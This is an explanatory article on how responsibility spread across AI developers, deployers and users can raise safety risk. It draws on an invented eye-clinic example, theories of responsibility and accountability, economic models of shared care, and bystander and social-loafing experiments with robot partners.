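# Diffusion of responsibility among AI developers, deployers and users as a risk factor

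## What it means for responsibility to be spread across developers, deployers and users

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each party in a group to do less because others could also act or answer for the result. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In artificial intelligence (AI), the group consists of developers, deployers and users. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system, called a "provider" in European Union law. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own service or operations. The user is the person who operates, instructs or supervises the system.

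Much AI safety research concerns model errors, meaning wrong, biased or unintended outputs or actions by the AI system itself. A smaller body of work treats the division of duties among the people and organisations involved as a separate hazard. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, argue that conflicting or missing duties can create safety risks in systems such as driverless cars and diagnostic software. It is an empirical question whether such confusion makes failures more likely or more severe, and how much it adds to the effects of model errors. The evidence needs careful reading because people use "responsible" to mean several different things.

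### A clinic and its diagnostic tool

In an invented example, an eye clinic screens diabetic patients for retinal damage with a tool that reads photographs of the eye and marks each one "refer" or "no action". The tool's vendor adapted an image model that a larger technology firm rents out over the internet. A clinician looks at each result and signs the report.

| Party | Role | Knows | Can change |
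|---|---|---|---|
| Model firm | Developer of the model | The training data and the model's test results | The model, and the terms on which others use it |
| Vendor | Developer of the tool | How the tool turns the model's output into "refer" or "no action" | The cut-off, the on-screen warnings, the choice of model |
| Clinic | Deployer | Its patients, cameras and staffing | Whether to use the tool, and how much time staff have for checking |
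| Clinician | User | The patient and the photograph | One report at a time |

Suppose the clinic's old cameras take dim photographs, which the model reads poorly. The model firm may have seen weak results on dim images during testing, but it doesn't know which cameras each clinic uses. The clinic knows its cameras but has never seen the test results. The vendor deals with both and could connect the two facts if it thought to ask.

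This is a small AI supply chain, meaning the linked organisations whose data, models, software and services make up one working system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that firms in such chains depend on each other's work yet may understand little about actors even one or two steps away. According to Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, users also often know little about what happens upstream, although large corporate customers have some influence over their suppliers.

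A firm's role depends on what it does, so one firm can hold two roles. If the vendor ran its own screening service and sold finished reports, it would be a deployer as well as a developer. A clinic that retrained the tool on its own photographs would be doing part of a developer's work, perhaps without noticing that it had taken on a developer's duties.

### Senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for a missed diagnosis at the clinic may have several correct answers, because "responsible" has more than one sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

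Causal responsibility is the most general kind. An actor has it by being *a* cause of the outcome, even if not the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. At the clinic, a dim photograph, a model that reads dim photographs badly and a hurried check might together suffice for a missed case, with each necessary to the set. By this test, the clinic, the model firm and the clinician are all causally responsible, but the test does not rank them.

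Assigned duty, or role-responsibility, covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with a position. It mostly concerns what someone should do in the future. According to Porter and colleagues, a duty is assigned well if it is stated clearly, it suits the context, the actor can carry it out with the support available, and it does not conflict with the actor's other duties. A clinic that tells its clinician to examine every photograph closely, and then books forty patients an hour, has stated the duty clearly but has not given the clinician enough time to carry it out.

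Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. A person who causes harm does not always deserve blame, since the harm may be an accident. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. It can have tasks, but the duties stay with people and institutions.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for a harm. A party can be liable without being at fault or even causing the harm, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must compensate whom leaves out much that is useful in the broader concept. This omission is serious for safety because compensation comes only after the patient's eye is damaged,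 and asking who pays may never lead to asking who should have tested the dim photographs.

Accountability needs a separate definition, and the usual one comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing agency and leave parliament to act. Publishing information alone does not meet the definition. The vendor is being transparent if it puts accuracy figures on its website, and it becomes accountable once a medical regulator can ask how it arrived at them and stop sales if the answer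 is poor.

Bovens treats accountability as retrospective but adds that it also serves prevention and anticipation. This links accountability to risk, because a firm that expects someone to question it later has a reason to be careful now, and that reason weakens if the firm expects someone else to be questioned instead.

### Four problems that people run together

Diffusion of responsibility, as defined above, means that people take less care before or during an event, whereas the problem of many hands is the difficulty of judging who was responsible, usually afterwards. Thompson (1980) described the second problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that the usual responses, which rely on hierarchy or collective responsibility, distort the idea of moral responsibility, and he preferred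 to ask what each official had caused and willed. Either problem can occur without the other. A dozen engineers may all work carefully and still produce an outcome for which nobody can apportion responsibility, which is a problem of many hands without diffusion. Diffusion can occur alone when two night-shift operators each leave an alarm to the other, although the rota shows whose it was.

They can also reinforce each other. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, a later work on organisational disasters, Thompson (2014) observed that people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. He added that no one is likely to do anything about a failure if no one, or everyone, is responsible for it.

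The responsibility gap is a stronger claim, that for some harms nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. He says societies had a workable rule for machines, under which the operator answers for the consequences if a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker answers if it does not. The operating manual marks the transfer of control, since it tells the operator what the machine will do. The rule fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour because it has changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. He argues that nobody had enough control to be held responsible fairly, since the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay and the operator did not command it.

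In another of his examples, similar to the eye clinic, a system meant for places without an experienced pathologist diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias says that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm, because the programmer did the best possible and the machine's limits were known. Yet people chose which kind of error to tolerate and chose to use the system where no expert could check it. Matthias allows, in a note on the lift, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a machine without proper warnings. His argument is much stronger for a specific output that nobody could foresee than for the choices around it. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the responsibility gap reduces to the problem of many hands and to questions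 about collective agency.

Deliberate blame-shifting, unlike the other three, requires a motive. The vendor's contract might state that the clinician remains responsible for every report, while the tool gives the clinician no way to judge when to doubt it. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for outputs that the operator did not create and may not understand. The motive affects which remedies work, because a clearer list of duties helps a firm that honestly did not know a test was its job, but a firm that benefits from the vagueness has reason to resist one.

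### Nissenbaum's barriers and Kiener's objection

Several of these problems appear in a list that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum drew up in 1996, well before machine learning became common in products. She named four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, take as their starting point:

- **Many hands.** Several people or firms contributed, so each can point to the rest.
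- **Bugs.** Developers present errors as an unavoidable feature of software, and so as nobody's fault.
- **Blaming the computer.** The clinic tells the patient that "the system" made the decision.
- **Ownership without liability.** A firm keeps the profits and property rights in its software while disclaiming the harm it does.

The excuse that bugs are inevitable is weaker in safety engineering than elsewhere. Ryan and colleagues accept that some bugs always remain, but reducing them is standard practice in the field, and developers should record the evidence in a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Machine learning has no agreed standard yet, however. Ryan and colleagues found limited consensus and little evidence on what good practice is, which makes it hard for a developer to show that it did enough.

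Nguyen and colleagues think "barriers" to accountability is too hopeful a term. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 conditions under which, they argue, no amount of effort produces accountability. For example, an AI system cannot go to prison. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). In one incident, nobody could identify the person running the agent, which left the agent as the only identifiable actor. Their claim holds only while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. A rule that every agent must carry its operator's name would change that arrangement.

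Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, takes nearly the opposite view, that AI produces too many responsible parties. He relies on a modest notion of responsibility that he calls strict moral answerability. A person has to answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. His example is a lorry driver who takes every care and still runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but he owes the family an explanation, and we would think badly of him if he drove off saying it had nothing to do with him.

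Kiener then describes a crash with two contributors. Carol's software speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash because they both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it. The same applies to any tester, designer or regulator who meets those two conditions, and adding more people does not reduce anyone's responsibility. In practice, though, calling everyone to answer is unfeasible, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust.

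Kiener and Matthias disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Matthias is looking for someone with enough control to deserve blame or liability, whereas Kiener is looking for people who owe an explanation. After an accident, there could be nobody who deserves blame and thirty people who owe an explanation. Kiener sees no clear further need for blame once a fair practice of answering exists, unless the answers reveal fault. That may satisfy the victim's family, but it is less clear that a busy firm would run another round of tests just because it might have to explain itself. Both views can also lead to the same safety problem, in which no particular party expects to be questioned.

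### What the claim about risk says

Calling unclear responsibility a risk factor means that it makes harm more likely or more severe than it would be with the same system under clear duties. Unclear responsibility can contribute to harm without triggering it. Usually a model error is the trigger, and the division of duties affects how far its effects spread.

Some made-up figures show how model errors and unclear duties combine. Suppose the eye tool misses ten cases of disease in every thousand photographs. A clinician who knows that finding these misses is her job, and has time for it, finds eight, so two patients come to harm. If she believes instead that the vendor double-checks doubtful images, she finds only four, and six patients come to harm, although the model has not changed. A perfect model would have spared all six, and clear duties would have spared four of the same six. Because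 of this overlap, there is no single correct way to divide the harm between the model and the people, but one can ask how much harm each improvement would remove.

Unclear duties could do their damage by three routes.

**No one prevents the hazard before release.** The model firm leaves medical testing to the vendor because the vendor knows how the model will be used. The vendor assumes the model firm has tested the model on poor-quality images. Ryan and colleagues adapt a list from earlier safety research of ways a duty can fail, including when nobody assigns it, when two parties both hold it, or when nobody communicates it. A duty held by two parties can go unmet if each relies on the other.

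**No one catches the error in use.** The clinic relies on the clinician's check, and the clinician relies on the vendor's validation. Someone may well have a formal duty to check, but they don't carry it out because they lack the time or information, or trust that someone else already has.

**No one repairs the fault or learns from it.** The clinician corrects a wrong result, but the firm that developed the model never hears of it. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm in a supply chain: recourse, which halts it; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention. The clinic's insurer can pay one patient in full while the same fault continues to affect patients elsewhere. Thompson found a similar weakness in the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members chose not to assign individual blame, and wrote that information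 "was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Anyone redesigning the agencies afterwards could not tell from the report which posts to change.

Spread-out responsibility could plausibly lead to harm in these ways, but the definitions don't show how often it does. Ryan and colleagues use two examples, a fatal crash and a diabetes prediction tool, to demonstrate their method of mapping duties. The examples show that the method can expose gaps, but not how many accidents closing those gaps would prevent.

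Difficulty assigning blame after a harm is weak evidence that unclear duties contributed to it. A court might spend years dividing liability for a missed diagnosis among four parties who all knew their duties and performed them. In another case, everyone might blame the clinician who signed the report within a day, without discussing the confusion over who should have tested the cameras. To show that unclear duties contributed, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if one party had known the check was its job. That party must also have been able to get the information, and have had the power and time to act on it. If no ordinary test would have revealed the model's trouble with dim photographs, naming a person to run the tests would not have helped the patient.

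## Theory: why shared responsibility should reduce care, and when it should not

Two economic models of shared duties fit an AI supply chain well. In the first, any single party could remove a hazard, so each hopes another will do it. In the second, safety depends on everyone's effort, but each party gets only part of the benefit of its own work. Both models predict too little care, but for different reasons, so a remedy that works in one can fail in the other.

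### Waiting for someone else

In the eye-clinic example, suppose the model firm, the vendor and the clinic all know that the tool reads dim photographs badly. The model firm could retrain the model, the vendor could make the tool reject dim images, or the clinic could buy new cameras. Any one of these fixes would be enough, and all three parties would benefit no matter who made it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modeled situations like this as a game and linked its worst outcome to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists had observed in bystanders.

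Each of N parties gains b if anyone fixes the hazard, and a party that fixes it loses c, which is less than b. A party that acts is sure of b − c. A party that abstains gets the full b if someone else acts, and nothing if no one does. A party therefore does better to abstain if another party will act, and to act if none will.

Suppose the parties are identical, choose at the same moment and cannot agree on who goes. The usual prediction is then a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every party abstains with the same probability q and none can do better by changing its own behaviour. A party will leave its choice to chance only if both options pay equally well on average. The other N − 1 parties all abstain with probability q^(N−1), so abstaining is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)). Setting this equal to the value of acting gives:

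b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The hazard remains if all N parties abstain, which has probability q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The following results assume that a fix costs a fifth of what it is worth to each party (c/b = 0.2).

| Parties | Chance that a given party abstains | Chance that no one acts | Average number of parties that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
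| 2 | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 1.6 |

The last column shows that ten parties together do about as much work as two. But they sometimes duplicate it and sometimes leave it undone, so a count of safety fixes across the industry would not reveal the problem. The chance that nobody acts cannot exceed c/b, here 20%, however many parties join. Fixes with a high c/b are therefore more exposed to this problem than fixes with a low one. At c/b = 0.5, even two parties leave the hazard in place a quarter of the time.

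Real people volunteer more than the theory predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, analysed the choices of 301 students at the University of Mannheim. When acting cost half of what it was worth, 39% abstained in pairs and 72% in groups of five, against predictions of 50% and 84%. But volunteering may not keep falling as groups get larger. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game with groups of 3 to about 100 people and found no steady fall with size. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, showed that if players have some aversion to unknown odds, the chance that someone acts may fall with size in small groups but reach certainty in larger ones, where some people always volunteer.

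Some people also like to be the one who helps. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports an experiment in which one member of each group missed out on a $10 bonus, and any other member could give up $1 or $4 to help. Between 15% and 36% of subjects wanted to help even if others were willing to do it. The share was lowest when helping cost $4 and was anonymous. A large crowd is therefore likely to include someone who wants to help, but at 15%, a group of three would include no such person about 61% of the time, and AI supply chains are often short. It is also doubtful that firms get the same satisfaction from volunteering as people do.

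### Giving the job to one party

The volunteer's dilemma also has equilibria in which exactly one party acts and the rest abstain, but it is hard for the parties to settle on one. If everyone knows that the job is the vendor's, the model firm and the clinic abstain, and the vendor acts because it gets b − c by acting and nothing otherwise. The chance that all three parties leave the hazard in place falls from 9% to zero, without fines or a change in the number of parties.

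Naming the vendor in the contract works only if the vendor gains more from the fix than the fix costs it. If the vendor would gain 1 from a fix that costs 2, it needs a further incentive to act, however clear the contract is. Naming one party also stops the others from acting, so the fix depends on that party's reliability. If the vendor misses more than 9% of such fixes, because it is overloaded or never received the message, three parties unsure who was responsible would have made the fix more often. With ten parties, the break-even point is 17%.

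Perhaps nobody needs to name a responsible party when one is obviously best placed to act. Strangely, though, in the mixed equilibrium with two unequal parties, the better-placed party is less likely to act. Each must abstain often enough to keep the other indifferent between acting and abstaining, so each abstains with a probability equal to the other's cost-benefit ratio. If the ratio is 0.1 for the vendor and 0.5 for the clinic, the vendor abstains half the time and the clinic a tenth of the time. Diekmann illustrated the absurdity with three bystanders at a lake, where the only swimmer is the least likely to jump in.

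His students behaved more sensibly. In pairs with those same ratios, the player with the low cost abstained only 5% of the time and the other player 81%. Both players used the cost difference as a clue to who should act. But a small cost advantage was a poor substitute for being assigned the job. With ratios of 0.4 and 0.5, the player with the lower cost abstained 33% of the time in pairs and 70% in groups of five.

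The order in which the parties choose can also determine who acts. If they choose in turn and can see earlier choices, the last party will fix the hazard if nobody else has, because a payoff of b − c is better than zero. The earlier parties can predict this, so they leave the work to the last. In theory the patient is safe, but the work falls to the clinician at the end of the chain, who may be the person least able to do it.

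### When everyone's effort counts

Most safety work combines several measures that each prevent some of the harm, such as better training data, a more careful cut-off and a slower check by the clinician. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied the incentives in such cases. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

Suppose each unit of effort prevents harm worth 1, and effort e costs the party making it e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then e, so the efficient level for the group is e = 1 for each party. But if n parties share the benefit equally, each gains only 1/n from a unit of its own effort and stops at e = 1/n. Three firms each supply a third of the efficient effort, for a total of 1 instead of 3. If a fourth joins, each supplies a quarter and the total is still 1.

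Each firm in this example knows the hazard and its own tasks, and correctly predicts how the others will behave. A clearer list of duties would therefore change nothing, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it could solve the whole problem.

A different split would not help either. A party with share s of the benefit supplies effort s, so full effort from everyone requires every share to be 1. With n parties, the shares would then sum to n, but shares of a single benefit sum to 1. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that even an elaborate sharing formula fails when outsiders see only the total result. If the result falls slightly short, nobody knows who slacked, so the formula must cut everyone's reward by enough to deter each of them. Near the efficient point, the effort a slacker saves is worth about as much as the output the group loses. The cuts must therefore total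 about n times the lost output, but the amount available to share has fallen by only that loss.

Effort recovers if each party faces the full consequence of its own choice. If a failure does £1 million of harm, each of three firms could pay £1 million to the state. Each firm would then compare the whole benefit of care with its own cost and choose effort of 1. The payments would total £3 million, and Varian warns in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that paying victims a very large award may give people a reason to seek injury. Holmstrom's solution likewise needs an outsider to run a scheme that does not balance the budget. Even with an outsider, according to Rasmusen (1987) in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, such a scheme does not generally produce efficient effort if the parties are averse to risk, as a small vendor facing a ruinous fine might well be.

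The same shortfall can occur in a firm with no partners if most of the harm falls on outsiders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking AI output this way. Each deployer pays the full cost of its checks, but the resulting tools and knowledge help everyone. The deployer also bears only a fraction of the losses when unchecked output does damage. As that fraction approaches zero, so does the amount of checking. In the simple model above, a lone deployer that bears a third of the harm makes the same effort as one of three equal partners.

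### Judging each party's own conduct

Holmstrom's obstacle disappears if someone can observe what each party did. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and a party that falls below it pays for the resulting harm. The central result is that if the court sets the standard at the efficient level, there is an equilibrium in which every party meets it. Varian credits this result to the economist John Brown in 1973 and cites Shavell's 1987 book on accident law for a statement of it.

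Suppose due care is set at 1 for the same three firms, and two of them comply. The third would spend 0.5 on effort by complying. If it supplies only a third of a unit, it saves about 0.44 in effort but must pay for the 0.67 in extra harm it causes, so it does better to comply. When all three comply, nobody pays damages, and the problem of making shares add up does not arise. Varian notes that the argument also works when the weakest party's effort decides the outcome, or when efforts combine in any other way.

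The argument depends heavily on courts being able to tell whether a party took due care. Shavell's own *Strict Liability versus Negligence* assumes, for ease of exposition, that they can do so without difficulty. That is a large assumption for machine learning, where Ryan and colleagues found little agreement on what good practice is. Even when courts can judge care perfectly, a vendor that takes due care pays nothing under the rule for the accidents that still occur, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how many clinics to supply.

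A regulator can set minimum standards before any harm occurs, but it matters who has to meet them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it. The two divide the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety. If they split it evenly and all cost and revenue terms equal 1, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The efficient total is 1, so each supplies half the efficient effort, as two equal partners do in Holmstrom's model.

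A regulator might require the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly below what the two firms would have reached anyway. The developer then earns more by investing nothing and leaving the specialist to do all the work of meeting the rule. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero. If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1, safety is double the unregulated level and both firms earn 0.25. Each firm would have liked to promise the other this effort, but neither promise was believable without the rule.

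It is less clear how often a weak rule would backfire in practice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. In this model, deployers cut their safety work as the developer does more, but never by enough to lower the total amount of safety work. Minimum standards don't lower the total either. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

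In Tsoy's model, deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product takes business from rivals. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates with each deployer return only part of what that investment is worth to them. The deployers would be willing to pay together for a safer model, but they don't because each negotiates separately. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes and assumes perfect enforcement.

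### One party answerable, or all of them

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to AI agents and concludes that if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little to prevent it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's final step may be liable for the loss, while the designer of the faulty memory component is not.

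*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a project needs work from at least two members of a team. The members move in turn and can see what others have done, so they have no trouble coordinating. Their manager sees only whether the project succeeded, and she blames a member only if she can infer that this person caused the failure. If she makes the whole team responsible, she cannot tell afterwards who should have acted, so she blames no one. The members foresee this and do nothing. Naming one member as responsible solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot blame the others. If she can, naming someone has no effect, because she still cannot tell who caused the failure.

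The two recommendations depend on different facts. A court that can examine each firm's records can judge each firm's care separately, so it need not exempt anyone. Li and Schnedler's manager has no such records, and the member she names can get help because colleagues feel bound to give it. An eye clinic cannot count on such help from a large technology firm. If the clinic were solely answerable, it would have a strong reason to want a better model but could obtain one only if its contracts let it demand changes.

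### Knowledge, time and the number of parties

All of these models assume that the parties know about the hazard. Suppose instead that the clinic alone is responsible and would lose 100 if the tool failed on dim images. A test and repair would cost 20, so the clinic should pay for it if it thinks the chance of a failure is above 20%. But it has never seen the model firm's test results and puts the chance at 5%, so it expects the work to save only 5. It does nothing, although its incentives are perfect. Showing the clinic the test results would be much cheaper than raising the penalty above 400, four times the harm, which is what it would take to change its mind. A penalty that large would also push the clinic into chasing many hazards that do not exist.

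*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) makes the related point that an outsider who rewards or punishes a whole group can make its members work harder without getting them to pool what they know. In its example from professional cycling, the sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that managers had his team work for a rider who was unwell that day, while he was strong, so the team's effort went to the wrong rider.

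Limited control reduces care in much the same way. Suppose a clinician bears the full consequence of every missed diagnosis but sees forty patients an hour, which makes each unit of care four times as hard to provide. In the effort model, she supplies a quarter of a unit, the same as one of four partners with a normal workload. More blame would not help, because she already takes the whole harm into account, but the clinic could help by booking fewer patients.

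Adding parties can make a system more or less safe. Varian compared systems that depend on the sum of everyone's effort with systems that are only as reliable as their weakest contributor. When parties differ in their costs, adding more of them tends to make sum-of-effort systems more reliable, because the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does the work. It tends to make weakest-contributor systems less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high cost of care. If the parties are identical, a weakest-contributor system is equally reliable at any size. In Tsoy's model, adding deployers can lower total safety when there are few of them and raise it when there are many, because the developer then earns a return on its work from more customers.

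Merging the firms in a chain would therefore not necessarily make it safer. In the effort model, a single company that bears a tenth of the harm it causes makes a tenth of the efficient effort, while three separate firms that each face the full consequences make the full efficient effort. Theory predicts the most harm where the party that could prevent it with little effort doesn't know about the hazard, cannot act on it or escapes most of the consequences, which can happen with two parties as easily as with ten.

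## Controlled experiments: effort and blame when people share a task with AI

Economic theory predicts that people will take less care when someone else could act, or when they get only part of the benefit of acting. Experimenters can test this by giving some people a task alone and others the same task with a partner. Psychologists have done this with human partners for decades, and a few have recently used robots, chatbots or other computer systems instead. In experiments on blame, participants read about a failure involving a human and an AI system and say who was responsible.

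### Bystanders who could not see each other

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) staged a medical emergency over an intercom. Each participant, a New York University student, sat alone in a room and discussed the strains of college life with other students, whose voices were recordings. One of the recorded speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. The experimenter had promised not to listen, and only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not find out what anyone else was doing about the seizure. Darley and Latané timed how long each participant took to leave the room and report it.

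The students believed that zero, one or four other people could also hear the victim.

| Other bystanders | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report | Calculated chance that at least one bystander would report it before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 1 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 4 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one bystander helps, using the paper's formula 1 − (1 − P)^n, where n is the number of bystanders and P is the chance that a given bystander helps. Each of five bystanders was much less likely to help than a lone bystander, but by the end of the seizure the chance that at least one of the five had helped was almost the same as for a lone bystander. The victim would still have waited longer with five bystanders, since none of them had gone for help after 45 seconds, when a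 lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having done so.

The students had little insight into how the other listeners affected them. Those in the larger groups told the researchers that they knew other people were listening, but that it had made no difference to what they did. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Their hands trembled, and they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to help.

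With only 13 students in the smallest and largest groups, the exact percentages are uncertain, but later research supports the general pattern. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced an individual's helping by a modest 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise faster and more clearly. Most AI errors are very hard to recognise. At the eye clinic, a wrong "no action" looks exactly like a correct one, so nothing about it would prompt a clinician or a vendor to act.

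In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 91% of the conflicts, though on average fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present did so. Each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%.

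This finding is compatible with the intercom experiment, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, not whether each person became less likely to help. But it gives little reason to expect that someone in an AI supply chain will step in. People in a street can see the fight and whether anyone else is moving, whereas a clinic cannot see whether its vendor is testing with dim photographs. There are also seldom sixteen parties able to fix a fault in a diagnostic tool.

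### Searching for defects after a robot

The research relevant to checking a colleague's work concerns social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, trace the idea to a 1913 experiment by Maximilien Ringelmann, in which men pulled on a rope. The larger the group, the further its pull fell short of the sum of what its members could pull alone. Poor coordination could explain some of that loss, but later experiments also found a loss of motivation.

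People put less effort into a shared task when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner performs well and when their own work duplicates someone else's. At least the last two conditions apply to a person who checks the output of a good machine. Cymek and Manzey found the same effect between humans when they had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who did the whole job alone.

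Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested the same idea with a robot. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group received boards with red marks around defects, supposedly made by an industrial robot arm called Panda, and had to find any defects Panda had missed. These students had watched the robot photograph some boards and could hear it moving behind a partition as they worked. The robot did not actually inspect any boards, and the researchers chose which defects to mark.

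The boards contained 96 defects. Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images and 19 of the 24 in the last block. Of the five defects that Panda missed, the students who worked alone found an average of 4.2, and those who worked with the robot found 3.3. The analysis covered 42 students.

Nothing else the researchers measured differed significantly between the groups. Students in both groups uncovered about 90% of each board. Both groups spent about 19 seconds on each image at the start and 11 seconds by the end. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups agreed strongly that they had put a lot of effort into the search and had done a very good job, and said they felt responsible for the task.

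The students with the robot kept moving the square across the board, but Cymek and colleagues suggest they paid less attention to what it showed. The researchers compare this to an earlier study in which most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. The behaviour also resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the researchers are right, a manager who monitored how long inspectors spent on each board would not have noticed a problem.

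But the evidence for the gap is fairly weak. Each group had about twenty students, with five chances per student. The paper reports p = .029, but its test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to a two-sided p of about .07, so the reported value appears to come from a one-sided test. A rough 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper, runs from 0.1 to 1.8 defects.

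It is also uncertain whether sharing the task caused the gap. By the last block, students working alone had come across dozens of unmarked defects, while those working with the robot had spent about an hour searching 240 images that contained none. People may become less attentive when what they are looking for never turns up, regardless of whether anyone else is responsible for finding it. Separating the two explanations would have required a third group that searched alone for equally rare defects. If rarity is the cause, telling inspectors that they are responsible for the result will do little, and planting a few known defects for them to find might work better.

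Other experiments with machine partners add little evidence. Cymek and colleagues describe one by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people packed coloured cotton balls into gift bags, either alone or with a human or robot partner. The number of bags and mistakes did not differ between these conditions, although people with a robot partner tended to report the least effort. Stieglitz and colleagues had 102 people judge whether car reviews were recommendations, with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. They report signs of loafing and a tendency to hand responsibility to the chatbot. But nobody in that experiment worked alone for comparison. Participants also rated their own loafing, and one statement on the scale was that the assistant had helped them finish more quickly. People might agree with that only because the chatbot was useful.

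### What the second check is worth

A second check should reduce errors sharply, because a defect has to get past both checkers. The share of defects that a robot and a human both miss is:

share the robot misses × share of those that the human also misses

In the circuit-board experiment, the robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%. Students working alone missed about 15% of those five. If students working with the robot had been as careful, each pair would have missed about 0.8% of all defects (5.2% × 0.15). But they missed 34% of the five, which raises the share missed by the pair to about 1.8%.

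The pair still does far better than either member alone. Students working alone missed about 20% of defects over the whole session, or 2,000 out of 10,000, and the robot alone would miss about 520. Even a less attentive human catches two-thirds of the defects the robot misses, so removing the human would almost triple the number missed. The danger is that a factory will plan on the 0.8% figure. To reach it with the human performance observed, the factory would need a robot that missed only 2.4% of defects, less than half this robot's rate.

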